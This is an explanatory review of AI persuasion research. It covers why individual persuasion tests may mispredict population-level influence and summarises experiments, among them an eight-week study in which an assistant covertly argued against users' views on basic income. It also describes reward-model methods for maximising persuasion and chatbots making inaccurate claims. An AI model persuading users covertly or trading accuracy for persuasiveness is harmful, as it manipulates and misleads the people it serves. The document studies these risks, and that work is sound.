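# Why individual persuasion tests may mispredict population-level AI influence

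## The step from one person's opinion to a population's

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. Researchers, AI companies and governments study it mainly because it could affect elections and public debate. Nearly all studies measure it one person at a time. A researcher pays someone to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position, then records how much that person's opinion changes. But elections depend on the opinions of millions of people, and predicting how a society's opinion will change from these individual results requires further assumptions about who hears the AI, how long the change lasts and what people pass on to each other.

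Two studies from 2026 found very different effects of AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that in text conversations about British policy, AI systems moved people 4.6 points further on a 0–100 scale than elite competitive debaters did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did.

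These findings are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who were already in a political argument, while Velez and colleagues studied people who mostly talked to a chatbot about other things. Both teams measured only the people they recruited, not those people's friends, families or workmates, so neither figure is an effect on a population. How AI affects a whole society's opinions is still disputed.

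### How a persuasion test works

In a one-on-one persuasion test, each participant talks with, or receives a message from, one persuader, and researchers measure how much the participant's opinion changes. The main study by Hackenburg and colleagues had a typical design. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to talk either with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them or, as a control, with a chatbot about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same stance again.

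Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their politics and stubbornness, so a difference that appears afterwards comes from the conversation. The control conversation accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, since people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice, and fifteen minutes with a pleasant chatbot might make anyone more agreeable.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the people assigned to persuasion and those assigned to the control. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The persuasion group rose 12 points, but the control group rose 2, so the effect is 10 points. Persuasion could have moved everyone 10 points, or it could have moved one person in five 50 points and had no effect on the rest.

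Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 3 points. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved opinions on basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. That was 0.49 points on their five-point scale, or roughly 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect of the eight weeks of quiet persuasion was 0.034 standard deviations, or a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale.

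They also calculated that the open conversation would shift a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. This figure is larger than the 12 points partly because it counts people who change their vote, rather than how far opinions move on the scale. Someone who goes from neutral to mildly in favour moves only slightly on the scale but counts as a whole changed vote. Readers who confuse the two kinds of point can easily misjudge how persuasion studies compare.

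Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) observe in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most studies of persuasion by language models use randomized trials with surveys before and after to measure short-term attitude change. They grant that such trials are good at establishing causes, but object that persuasion in the fuller sense unfolds over time and includes what people go on to do.

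### The parts of a population effect

The population effect is the difference in a whole population's average opinion or behaviour between a world with the AI influence and the same world without it. Nobody can observe both worlds, so anyone who wants the number has to build it up from parts. Three of them multiply together:

effect on the people reached × share of the population reached × share of the effect that lasts

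Take a city of a million adults and a chatbot that scores 10 points in a persuasion test. Suppose 5% of the adults, 50,000 people, have a conversation like the one in the test. On the day, those people stand 10 points higher on average, which lifts the city's average by half a point. Suppose that some months later 15% of the change survives. The 50,000 now stand 1.5 points higher, and the city's average has moved by

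10 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.075 points.

The inputs are invented, but the arithmetic shows how a chatbot can have a large effect in a test and a negligible effect on a population. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double the population effect, but so would doubling its reach from 5% of the city to 10%. A test with no follow-up survey measures only the immediate change in opinion.

Reaching people with a persuasive message is harder than one might expect. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money, and midway through the study they added platform features that nudged users towards economic topics. Even so, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot.

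The multiplication also assumes that the people reached resemble the people tested and get the same treatment. Someone who starts a political conversation with a chatbot unprompted may hold firmer views than a paid participant, or may be more open to argument. Users may also encounter only a passing remark in a chat about household budgets, rather than a 14-minute debate. The true figure is higher than the product of the averages if the AI mostly reaches people who are easy to persuade, and lower if it mostly reaches people who have made up their minds.

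Two further parts are harder to fit into the multiplication. One is spillover, in which people persuaded by the AI change the opinions of people who were not. In the example, 950,000 adults never spoke to the chatbot, but they live and work with the 50,000 who did. If every lasting point of change among the 50,000 caused one more point among the others, the population effect would double to 0.15 points. Spillover would have to multiply the effect by about 133 to raise the city's average to the 10 points of the original test.

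Rival persuaders also respond, and their messages can cancel out. Iyengar and Simon (2000), in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, argued that this is why persuasion leaves few traces in most election campaigns. On their account, an effect should be visible only where one candidate has a large advantage in resources or skill, which rarely if ever happens in American presidential races. If one party's chatbots raise its support by two points and the other party's chatbots lower it by two, the polls don't move, yet either party would lose two points by switching its chatbots off. The size of the effect therefore depends on what "the same world without the AI influence" means. It is two points if only one party's AI is removed and zero if everyone's is. A test with a single persuader and no opponent most closely resembles a campaign in which the other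 side stays silent.

### Interference

Spillover causes a problem for the experiment itself as well as for the sum that follows it. Statisticians describe the problem with a notation for potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under different assignments. Let z_i stand for what person i receives: 1 for the persuasive conversation, 0 for none. Let z_−i stand for the list of what everybody else receives. Then

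Y_i(z_i, z_−i)

is the opinion that person i would hold, given both. Interference is the condition in which one person's outcome depends on what other people were assigned to, so that changing z_−i changes Y_i even when z_i stays the same. The idea is old: *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) traces it back at least to 1916. But the traditional methods of causal inference assume that there is none, as *Causal inference under interference* (2025) notes. They drop the second argument and write Y_i(z_i), as if each participant lived alone.

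Individual persuasion tests can miss the effect of other people's chatbot use. In a hypothetical case, Ana rates a policy from 0 to 100, and her rating depends both on whether she talks to the chatbot and on whether the people around her do.

| | Nobody else talks to the chatbot | Everybody else does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not | 50 | 53 |
| Ana does | 58 | 60 |

The direct effect is the change from Ana's own conversation while everyone else's situation stays fixed. If nobody else has talked to the chatbot, it is 58 − 50 = 8 points. The spillover effect is the change from other people's conversations while Ana's own situation stays fixed, which is 3 points if she has not talked to the chatbot and 2 if she has. The total effect changes both at once and is 60 − 50 = 10 points. This total splits into 8 + 2 if Ana talks to the chatbot first, or 3 + 7 if everyone else does. *When Treatments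 Spill Over* (2026) gives the general form of this split, in which the size of each piece depends on the order. The direct effect of a persuasive AI can therefore vary with how many other people the AI has already reached.

A persuasion test usually recruits a few thousand strangers from across a country. Hardly any of their acquaintances are in the study, so the participants all fall in the left-hand column, and the test finds the 8. Researchers can treat this as the total effect only if there is no interference. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that the spillover effect is then zero and the total effect equals the direct effect.

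Recruiting people who know each other does not help by itself. Suppose a researcher assigns a random half of Ana's town to the chatbot, and that half the exposure produces half the spillover. People like Ana in the control group end at 51.5 because their persuaded friends have talked to them, so the control group no longer shows what the town would look like without the AI. People like Ana in the persuasion group end at 59. The measured difference is 7.5 points, which is further from the true total of 10 than the result of the test on strangers.

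*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) gives this literature's definition of the total effect, which compares a world where everyone receives the treatment with one where no one does. Real exposure to a persuasive AI falls somewhere between. The population effect is the average difference between each person's opinion under the exposure that actually occurs and what that opinion would have been if no one had been exposed. For the 95% of the city whom the chatbot never reached, that difference comes entirely from spillover.

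### Ties, neighbours and clustering

For most people, only a small part of the list z_−i can matter. Ana hears the opinions of her sister and her colleagues, not of a stranger across the city. Researchers describe who can influence whom as a network. A tie in the network is a relationship between two people, such as a friendship or a link on social media, and a person's neighbours are the people they have ties with, wherever they live. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) makes the common simplifying assumption that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and on the proportion of their neighbours who received the treatment.

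The proportion leaves out how the neighbours connect to each other. Clustering is how far a person's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. Four neighbours form six possible pairs, and if three of those pairs know each other, the clustering around that person is one half. Families, village streets and small workplaces have high clustering. A long tie joins two people whose circles otherwise barely overlap, such as cousins in different countries. Without that tie, news would have to pass through many other people to get from one to the other.

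In a tight cluster, a person can hear the same opinion from several others, but much of the talk stays inside the cluster. A long tie carries an opinion to people who have not heard it, but they hear it from only one source.

### Hovland's discrepancy

Long before chatbots, the psychologist Carl Hovland first clearly described the mismatch between persuasion in experiments and persuasion in society in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959). Experimenters showed people a message, measured the change in their attitudes, and found attitudes fairly easy to move. Survey researchers asked people what they had seen or heard and what they thought, and concluded that mass communication affected few individuals.

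Hovland attributed much of the conflict between experiments and surveys to their methods. An experimenter decides who gets the message, whereas outside the laboratory people mostly choose what to read and watch. Surveys also study people in their ordinary surroundings, where talking with friends and family influences them too. And surveys rely on people's reports of what they have seen, which are unreliable. *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research* (Iyengar, 2008) describes a set of experiments in which more than half of the people who had watched a political advertisement could not recall it some thirty minutes later. In another study, nearly half of a control group that had not seen a public service message said that they had seen it or could not remember. Errors this large make real effects look smaller, so some of the discrepancy came from surveys missing persuasion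 rather than experiments exaggerating it.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) made a cleaner comparison in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, using random assignment in both the laboratory and the field. They drew 12,000 people from one list of registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, and split them at random into two halves. They invited one half to a university laboratory, where the treatment group read four political stories from the local paper and then answered questions. In the other half, 3,000 households received a free month of the Sunday paper, which carried the same stories, and 3,000 did not. The researchers mailed a survey to all 6,000 households.

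The laboratory experiment produced significantly larger effects than the field experiment, especially on opinions clearly related to what the stories reported. Jerit and colleagues had expected this for three reasons: laboratory participants can hardly avoid the text, they know they are being studied, and they answer within minutes. The data partly supported the last reason, because the gap narrowed when the delays between reading and answering were more similar. The study used newspaper stories, not conversations, but all three reasons also apply to someone a researcher pays to argue with a chatbot.

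### An error in either direction

The real effect of AI persuasion may also be larger than a test result suggests. Velez and colleagues, whose own evidence points towards tests overstating the effect, give two reasons why tests may understate it. Participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas the assistant they use every day may have a good deal of information about them and some of their trust. A test also consists of one conversation, whereas an everyday assistant could return to a subject for weeks. In their experiment, neither advantage made up for how few opportunities the assistant had to persuade, but the experiment covered only one issue and one covert method.

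Spillover makes the direction of the error even harder to predict. Some people change their minds only after a certain number of their contacts have. If everyone in a town needs three contacts to change first, a researcher who tests residents one at a time, with one chatbot each, will find no effect. A campaign that wins over a few people in the same close circle by other means could still start a change that spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Individual tests can also overestimate influence. Someone whose opinion a chatbot has shifted by ten points may have four neighbours who disagree, and may return to the old opinion within a month.

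## What one-on-one experiments with AI persuaders find

Early experiments suggested that AI and human persuaders were about equally effective. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But most of those studies used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and seven of the twelve comparisons involved a single written message rather than a conversation. Later experiments tested newer models in conversation with far more people and found that AI was more persuasive than humans.

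### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British participants each talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to estimate how much each contributed to the persuasive effect.

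Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions 6.1 points on the 0–100 scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but with a much smaller study.

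Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with an extra 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training but about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a second model, called a reward model, which learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models, but only 0.6 points to the effect of the leading commercial models. It also made a small model at least as persuasive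 as one version of GPT-4o, so people without access to the best models could still build an effective persuader.

Tailoring the argument to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive. Giving the model information about the user, such as age, party and reasons for their current view, added 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an earlier experiment with messages written by GPT-4, found no significant gain from tailoring.

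The instructions made a larger difference. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies tested, such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

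Those claims were often false. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the share fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when it was told to use facts and evidence. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start, but that nearly a third of its claims would be inaccurate.

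### Candidates in three elections

Opinions about famous politicians moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run before the 2024 American presidential election, in which 2,306 people were randomly matched with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Vargiu and Nai contrast this with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, although a point on a rating scale isn't equivalent to a percentage point of votes.

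The same team ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants respectively, according to Scientific American. The chatbots there shifted candidate ratings by about ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Massachusetts, the effect on opinions about legalising psychedelic drugs also reached double digits.

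Americans in 2024 had probably heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If familiarity makes people harder to persuade, tests on obscure policies will overstate how much the same chatbot could sway voters in a presidential race.

### AI against skilled persuaders

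Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most groups, they offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved them, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
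|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

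The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims but were not significantly more persuasive. Of the 275 people who tried to persuade someone about a policy in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

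In one arm of the study, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

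Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This supports the earlier finding about information, but it does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The slowed AI also wrote less and answered later, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three changes. AI was more persuasive than expert humans only when people received long replies quickly, so its lead could be much smaller where people expect short messages.

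The rules of the experiment may also have made the humans less persuasive. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. Everyone communicated in writing and with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people might be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or with a chatbot about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extended to real money, though giving away part of a bonus from the researchers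 is much easier than donating regularly from one's own account.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

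Earlier experiments had followed people for only one or two months. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. These results, together with the roughly 15% left after ten months, suggest that opinion change fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept fading at the first month's rate, less than 0.1% would have remained after ten months.

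The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. The ten-month result is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. Still, this result helps address the concern that participants in persuasion tests may simply tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect due only to politeness would be unlikely to show up months later.

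The effect on a population therefore depends heavily on when the conversations happen. In a city where 5% of adults had a conversation like these, the direct effect on average opinion would be about 0.6 points if they had it on election day and about 0.1 points if they had it ten months earlier. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week might keep the larger effect or even add to it, but no participant in the follow-up had been through a long campaign of repeated conversations.

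### Changing opinions and prompting action

A changed opinion matters to an election only if it affects what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

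The team then looked at whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean no linear relationship. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

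With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The results for particular strategies are stronger evidence of a gap between attitude and behaviour. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model choose freely among all the techniques, which included making a concrete plan to act and imagining the regret of not acting.

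Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from those who did. The researchers' checks suggest that this pattern is not explained by supporters having little room left to move on the opinion scale. More likely, opponents need reasons to change sides, while supporters may only need a push to act.

Ranking models by attitude change can therefore identify the wrong one as the greater risk. Suppose one chatbot moves opinions 12 points and raises petition signing by 10 percentage points, while another moves opinions 6 points and raises signing by 20. A test of opinions would rank the first chatbot higher, but a campaign that wants action from its existing supporters should choose the second. The second chatbot could help a party by raising turnout even if it changed nobody's mind. We don't know whether it would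 raise turnout, since voting takes more effort than signing a petition during a paid survey.

AI beat human canvassers both at changing opinions on policies and at raising donations. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI different instructions for the two tasks. For the donation experiment, they told it to explain what each donation would achieve, a strategy that had already worked for political action. The experiments therefore don't show whether a chatbot set up to change opinions would also have raised the most money.

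### Comparing models with each other and with advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 19,145 people. The conversations were about two American policies, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status. The main measure was the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so the effects are percentage-point differences in that share rather than points on an opinion scale.

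In their first experiment, chatbots arguing for lower fees raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people and the video an estimated 5.9%. The researchers based the video estimate on an adjusted result from an earlier study because a technical fault had left their own video blank.

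These figures compare the effect on each person reached. The median conversation lasted seven turns and included about 600 words from the chatbot, so it required considerably more attention than the video. A campaign can also show a video to people who don't want to discuss politics, so the video could have a larger effect on the population even though its effect on each person is smaller.

Averaged across instructions, the Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok 4 was the least, but the ranking changed with the instructions. The table shows the second experiment's results, in percentage points, for a plain request to persuade and for a request to persuade with information.

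| Model | Plain request | Request to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four with the plain request and the smallest with the request to use information. Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain. But the first experiment measured the same drop more precisely in an older model, GPT-4.1, whose effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

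This conflicts with the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that information was the most persuasive strategy, even though Chen and colleagues copied that team's instructions exactly in their first experiment. The two teams used different models, and Chen and colleagues studied only two issues, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. They also rated 4,790 conversations for the techniques the chatbots used. Suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a representative, was associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had no visible association. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already changing their mind.

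A model's place in such a ranking therefore depends on its instructions as well as on whether the test measures opinions or actions. A campaign would try many instructions and keep the best, so an evaluator who tries only one could badly underestimate a model's persuasiveness. Rankings also go out of date. The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are from the first half of 2026. In October 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) said it was surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems were, even those from three months earlier.

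### What the experiments establish and what they hold fixed

Random assignment makes it clear that the conversations caused the changes. The experiments also give a reasonable estimate of the size of the change once a conversation has taken place, and show that AI is more persuasive than skilled people in written exchanges with strangers. The experiments get these results by holding fixed several conditions that vary widely in ordinary life.

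The most important difference from everyday use is attention. Researchers pay participants, so almost everyone assigned to a conversation has one. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the discussion interesting, though they had already set time aside for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it uncertain whether people would keep up demanding political conversations on their own, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

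Each participant in these experiments hears one persuader and usually gives an opinion within minutes, before a friend or an opposing campaign can reply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose substantially, but the increase disappeared when participants later received a correction. Whether an effect measured in an uncontested test lasts in society could therefore depend on whether corrections reach the same people.

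A test with only one persuader can also understate influence, because some people change their minds only when several sources agree. None of these experiments varied how many sources a person heard from.

Finally, participants give their opinions in private. Spillover depends on what they would say in front of others, which may differ from what they believe. Costello and colleagues asked their participants to write mock social media posts after talking to the chatbot. Chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory and chatbots that argued against one both changed beliefs substantially, but those arguing against one had a large effect on the posts and those arguing for one had little. Two chatbots that are similarly persuasive to the people they talk to could therefore have very different effects on those people's friends.

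## Field experiments on whether persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps. People must first receive a message, by coming across it and giving it some attention, and then accept it, by changing their opinion. In a one-on-one persuasion test, researchers pay people to receive the message and measure whether they accept it. In a field experiment, researchers still assign people at random, but participants go about their ordinary lives and may never come across the message.

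Field experiments usually report an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to receive the persuasion, including people it never reached. If a leaflet moves its readers by 4 points and one household in four reads it, the intent-to-treat effect is 1 point. This is more useful than the effect on readers for predicting a population effect, because it already accounts for the share of people reached.

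### What campaigns achieved before chatbots

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American political campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Early contact often seemed to persuade voters when they were surveyed straight away, but the effect faded before election day.

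Low exposure is only part of the explanation. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched the advertisements inside a survey, so nearly everyone received the message, but an advertisement moved a candidate's ratings by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

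A small effect can still be worth paying for if it is cheap to deliver. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) pooled hundreds of studies of online advertising campaigns and found a positive average effect, but no detectable effect on people's willingness to act. Given the campaigns' reach and spending, the average effect works out to a cost of $3.41 per person influenced.

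### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues studied what a company could achieve by quietly changing the instructions of an assistant that people already used. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads, voice conversations and a phone app. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

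The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of basic income when the conversation allowed | Neutral topic |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Open attempt to change the user's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral topic |

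Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations with the chatbot. They could talk about anything, so the payment gave them a reason to use the chatbot but not to discuss politics.

Basic income was a favourable subject for the persuader. American politicians seldom discuss it, so fewer people have settled views on it. People as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have had similar ideas. An AI company might also want to promote it, since some developers see it as an answer to jobs lost to AI.

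The researchers compared the covert group with everyone who had used an ordinary assistant. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), about a tenth of the 0.36 from the overt conversation. In a hypothetical vote on monthly payments of $1,500, the covert effect was 1 percentage point (interval from −1.6 to 3.7). On the five-point opinion scale, it was 0.05 points, about what Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for a campaign advertisement.

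The covert figure is an average over everyone whose assistant had the hidden instruction, including those who never heard the argument, while the overt figure covers only people who have the conversation. A company with a million users could match its total covert effect by getting about 94,000 of them to sit through an openly persuasive chat, because the covert effect (0.034) is 9.4% of the overt one (0.36). Whether covert persuasion is the lesser threat therefore depends on how many people would agree to the overt kind.

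### Why the covert effect was so small

One explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added features to encourage talk about economics, and by the end 60% had encountered the subject. They estimate that reaching 60% without those features would have taken another 11 weeks.

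The assistant would have had even fewer chances to persuade users on other political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%.

The other explanation is that the messages did little to the people who received them. Velez and colleagues separated the two by estimating a complier effect, the average effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side by 51 percentage points. If it changed opinions only through those conversations, the 0.034 must all come from that half of the group, which gives them an effect of about

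0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The researchers' own figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion is therefore the product of two factors: about two because the argument never reached some people, and about five because it was weaker when it did reach them. Better delivery alone would have closed only a small part of the gap.

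The weakness isn't surprising given how little the assistant said about basic income. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt one. When the assistant argued against the policy, it also often acknowledged the benefits first.

Fading probably mattered too, because the survey measured the overt effect within minutes, whereas someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation that offered an opening within a day of the survey, the complier effect was 0.14, twice the overall figure. The comparison is only suggestive because those respondents used the chatbot differently from the rest, and 0.14 is still well below 0.36.

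More frequent persuasion did not visibly increase the effect. The researchers used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings for persuasion they would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the effect was no larger in the first group. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an extra effect of 0.038 for each standard deviation of predicted openings, which is more than the entire average effect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, had the same difficulty with partisan media and concluded that detecting a build-up over several doses would take an unrealistic number of participants.

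Velez and colleagues checked whether a badly designed persuader could have produced these results. In paid one-off conversations about basic income, the two models behind the platform moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. In a separate test during the first four weeks, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It secretly argued to half of them that social media was good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the difference was no longer detectable.

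In that pilot, the persuasion was hidden but the subject was set in advance. Its effect was five times that of the covert arguments for and against basic income. The comparison is loose because the issues differ, but it suggests that hidden persuasion can work reasonably well when users are already discussing the subject at length. If so, a covert persuader would have its best opportunities among people who bring up politics themselves.

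### Users' reactions and the limits of the experiment

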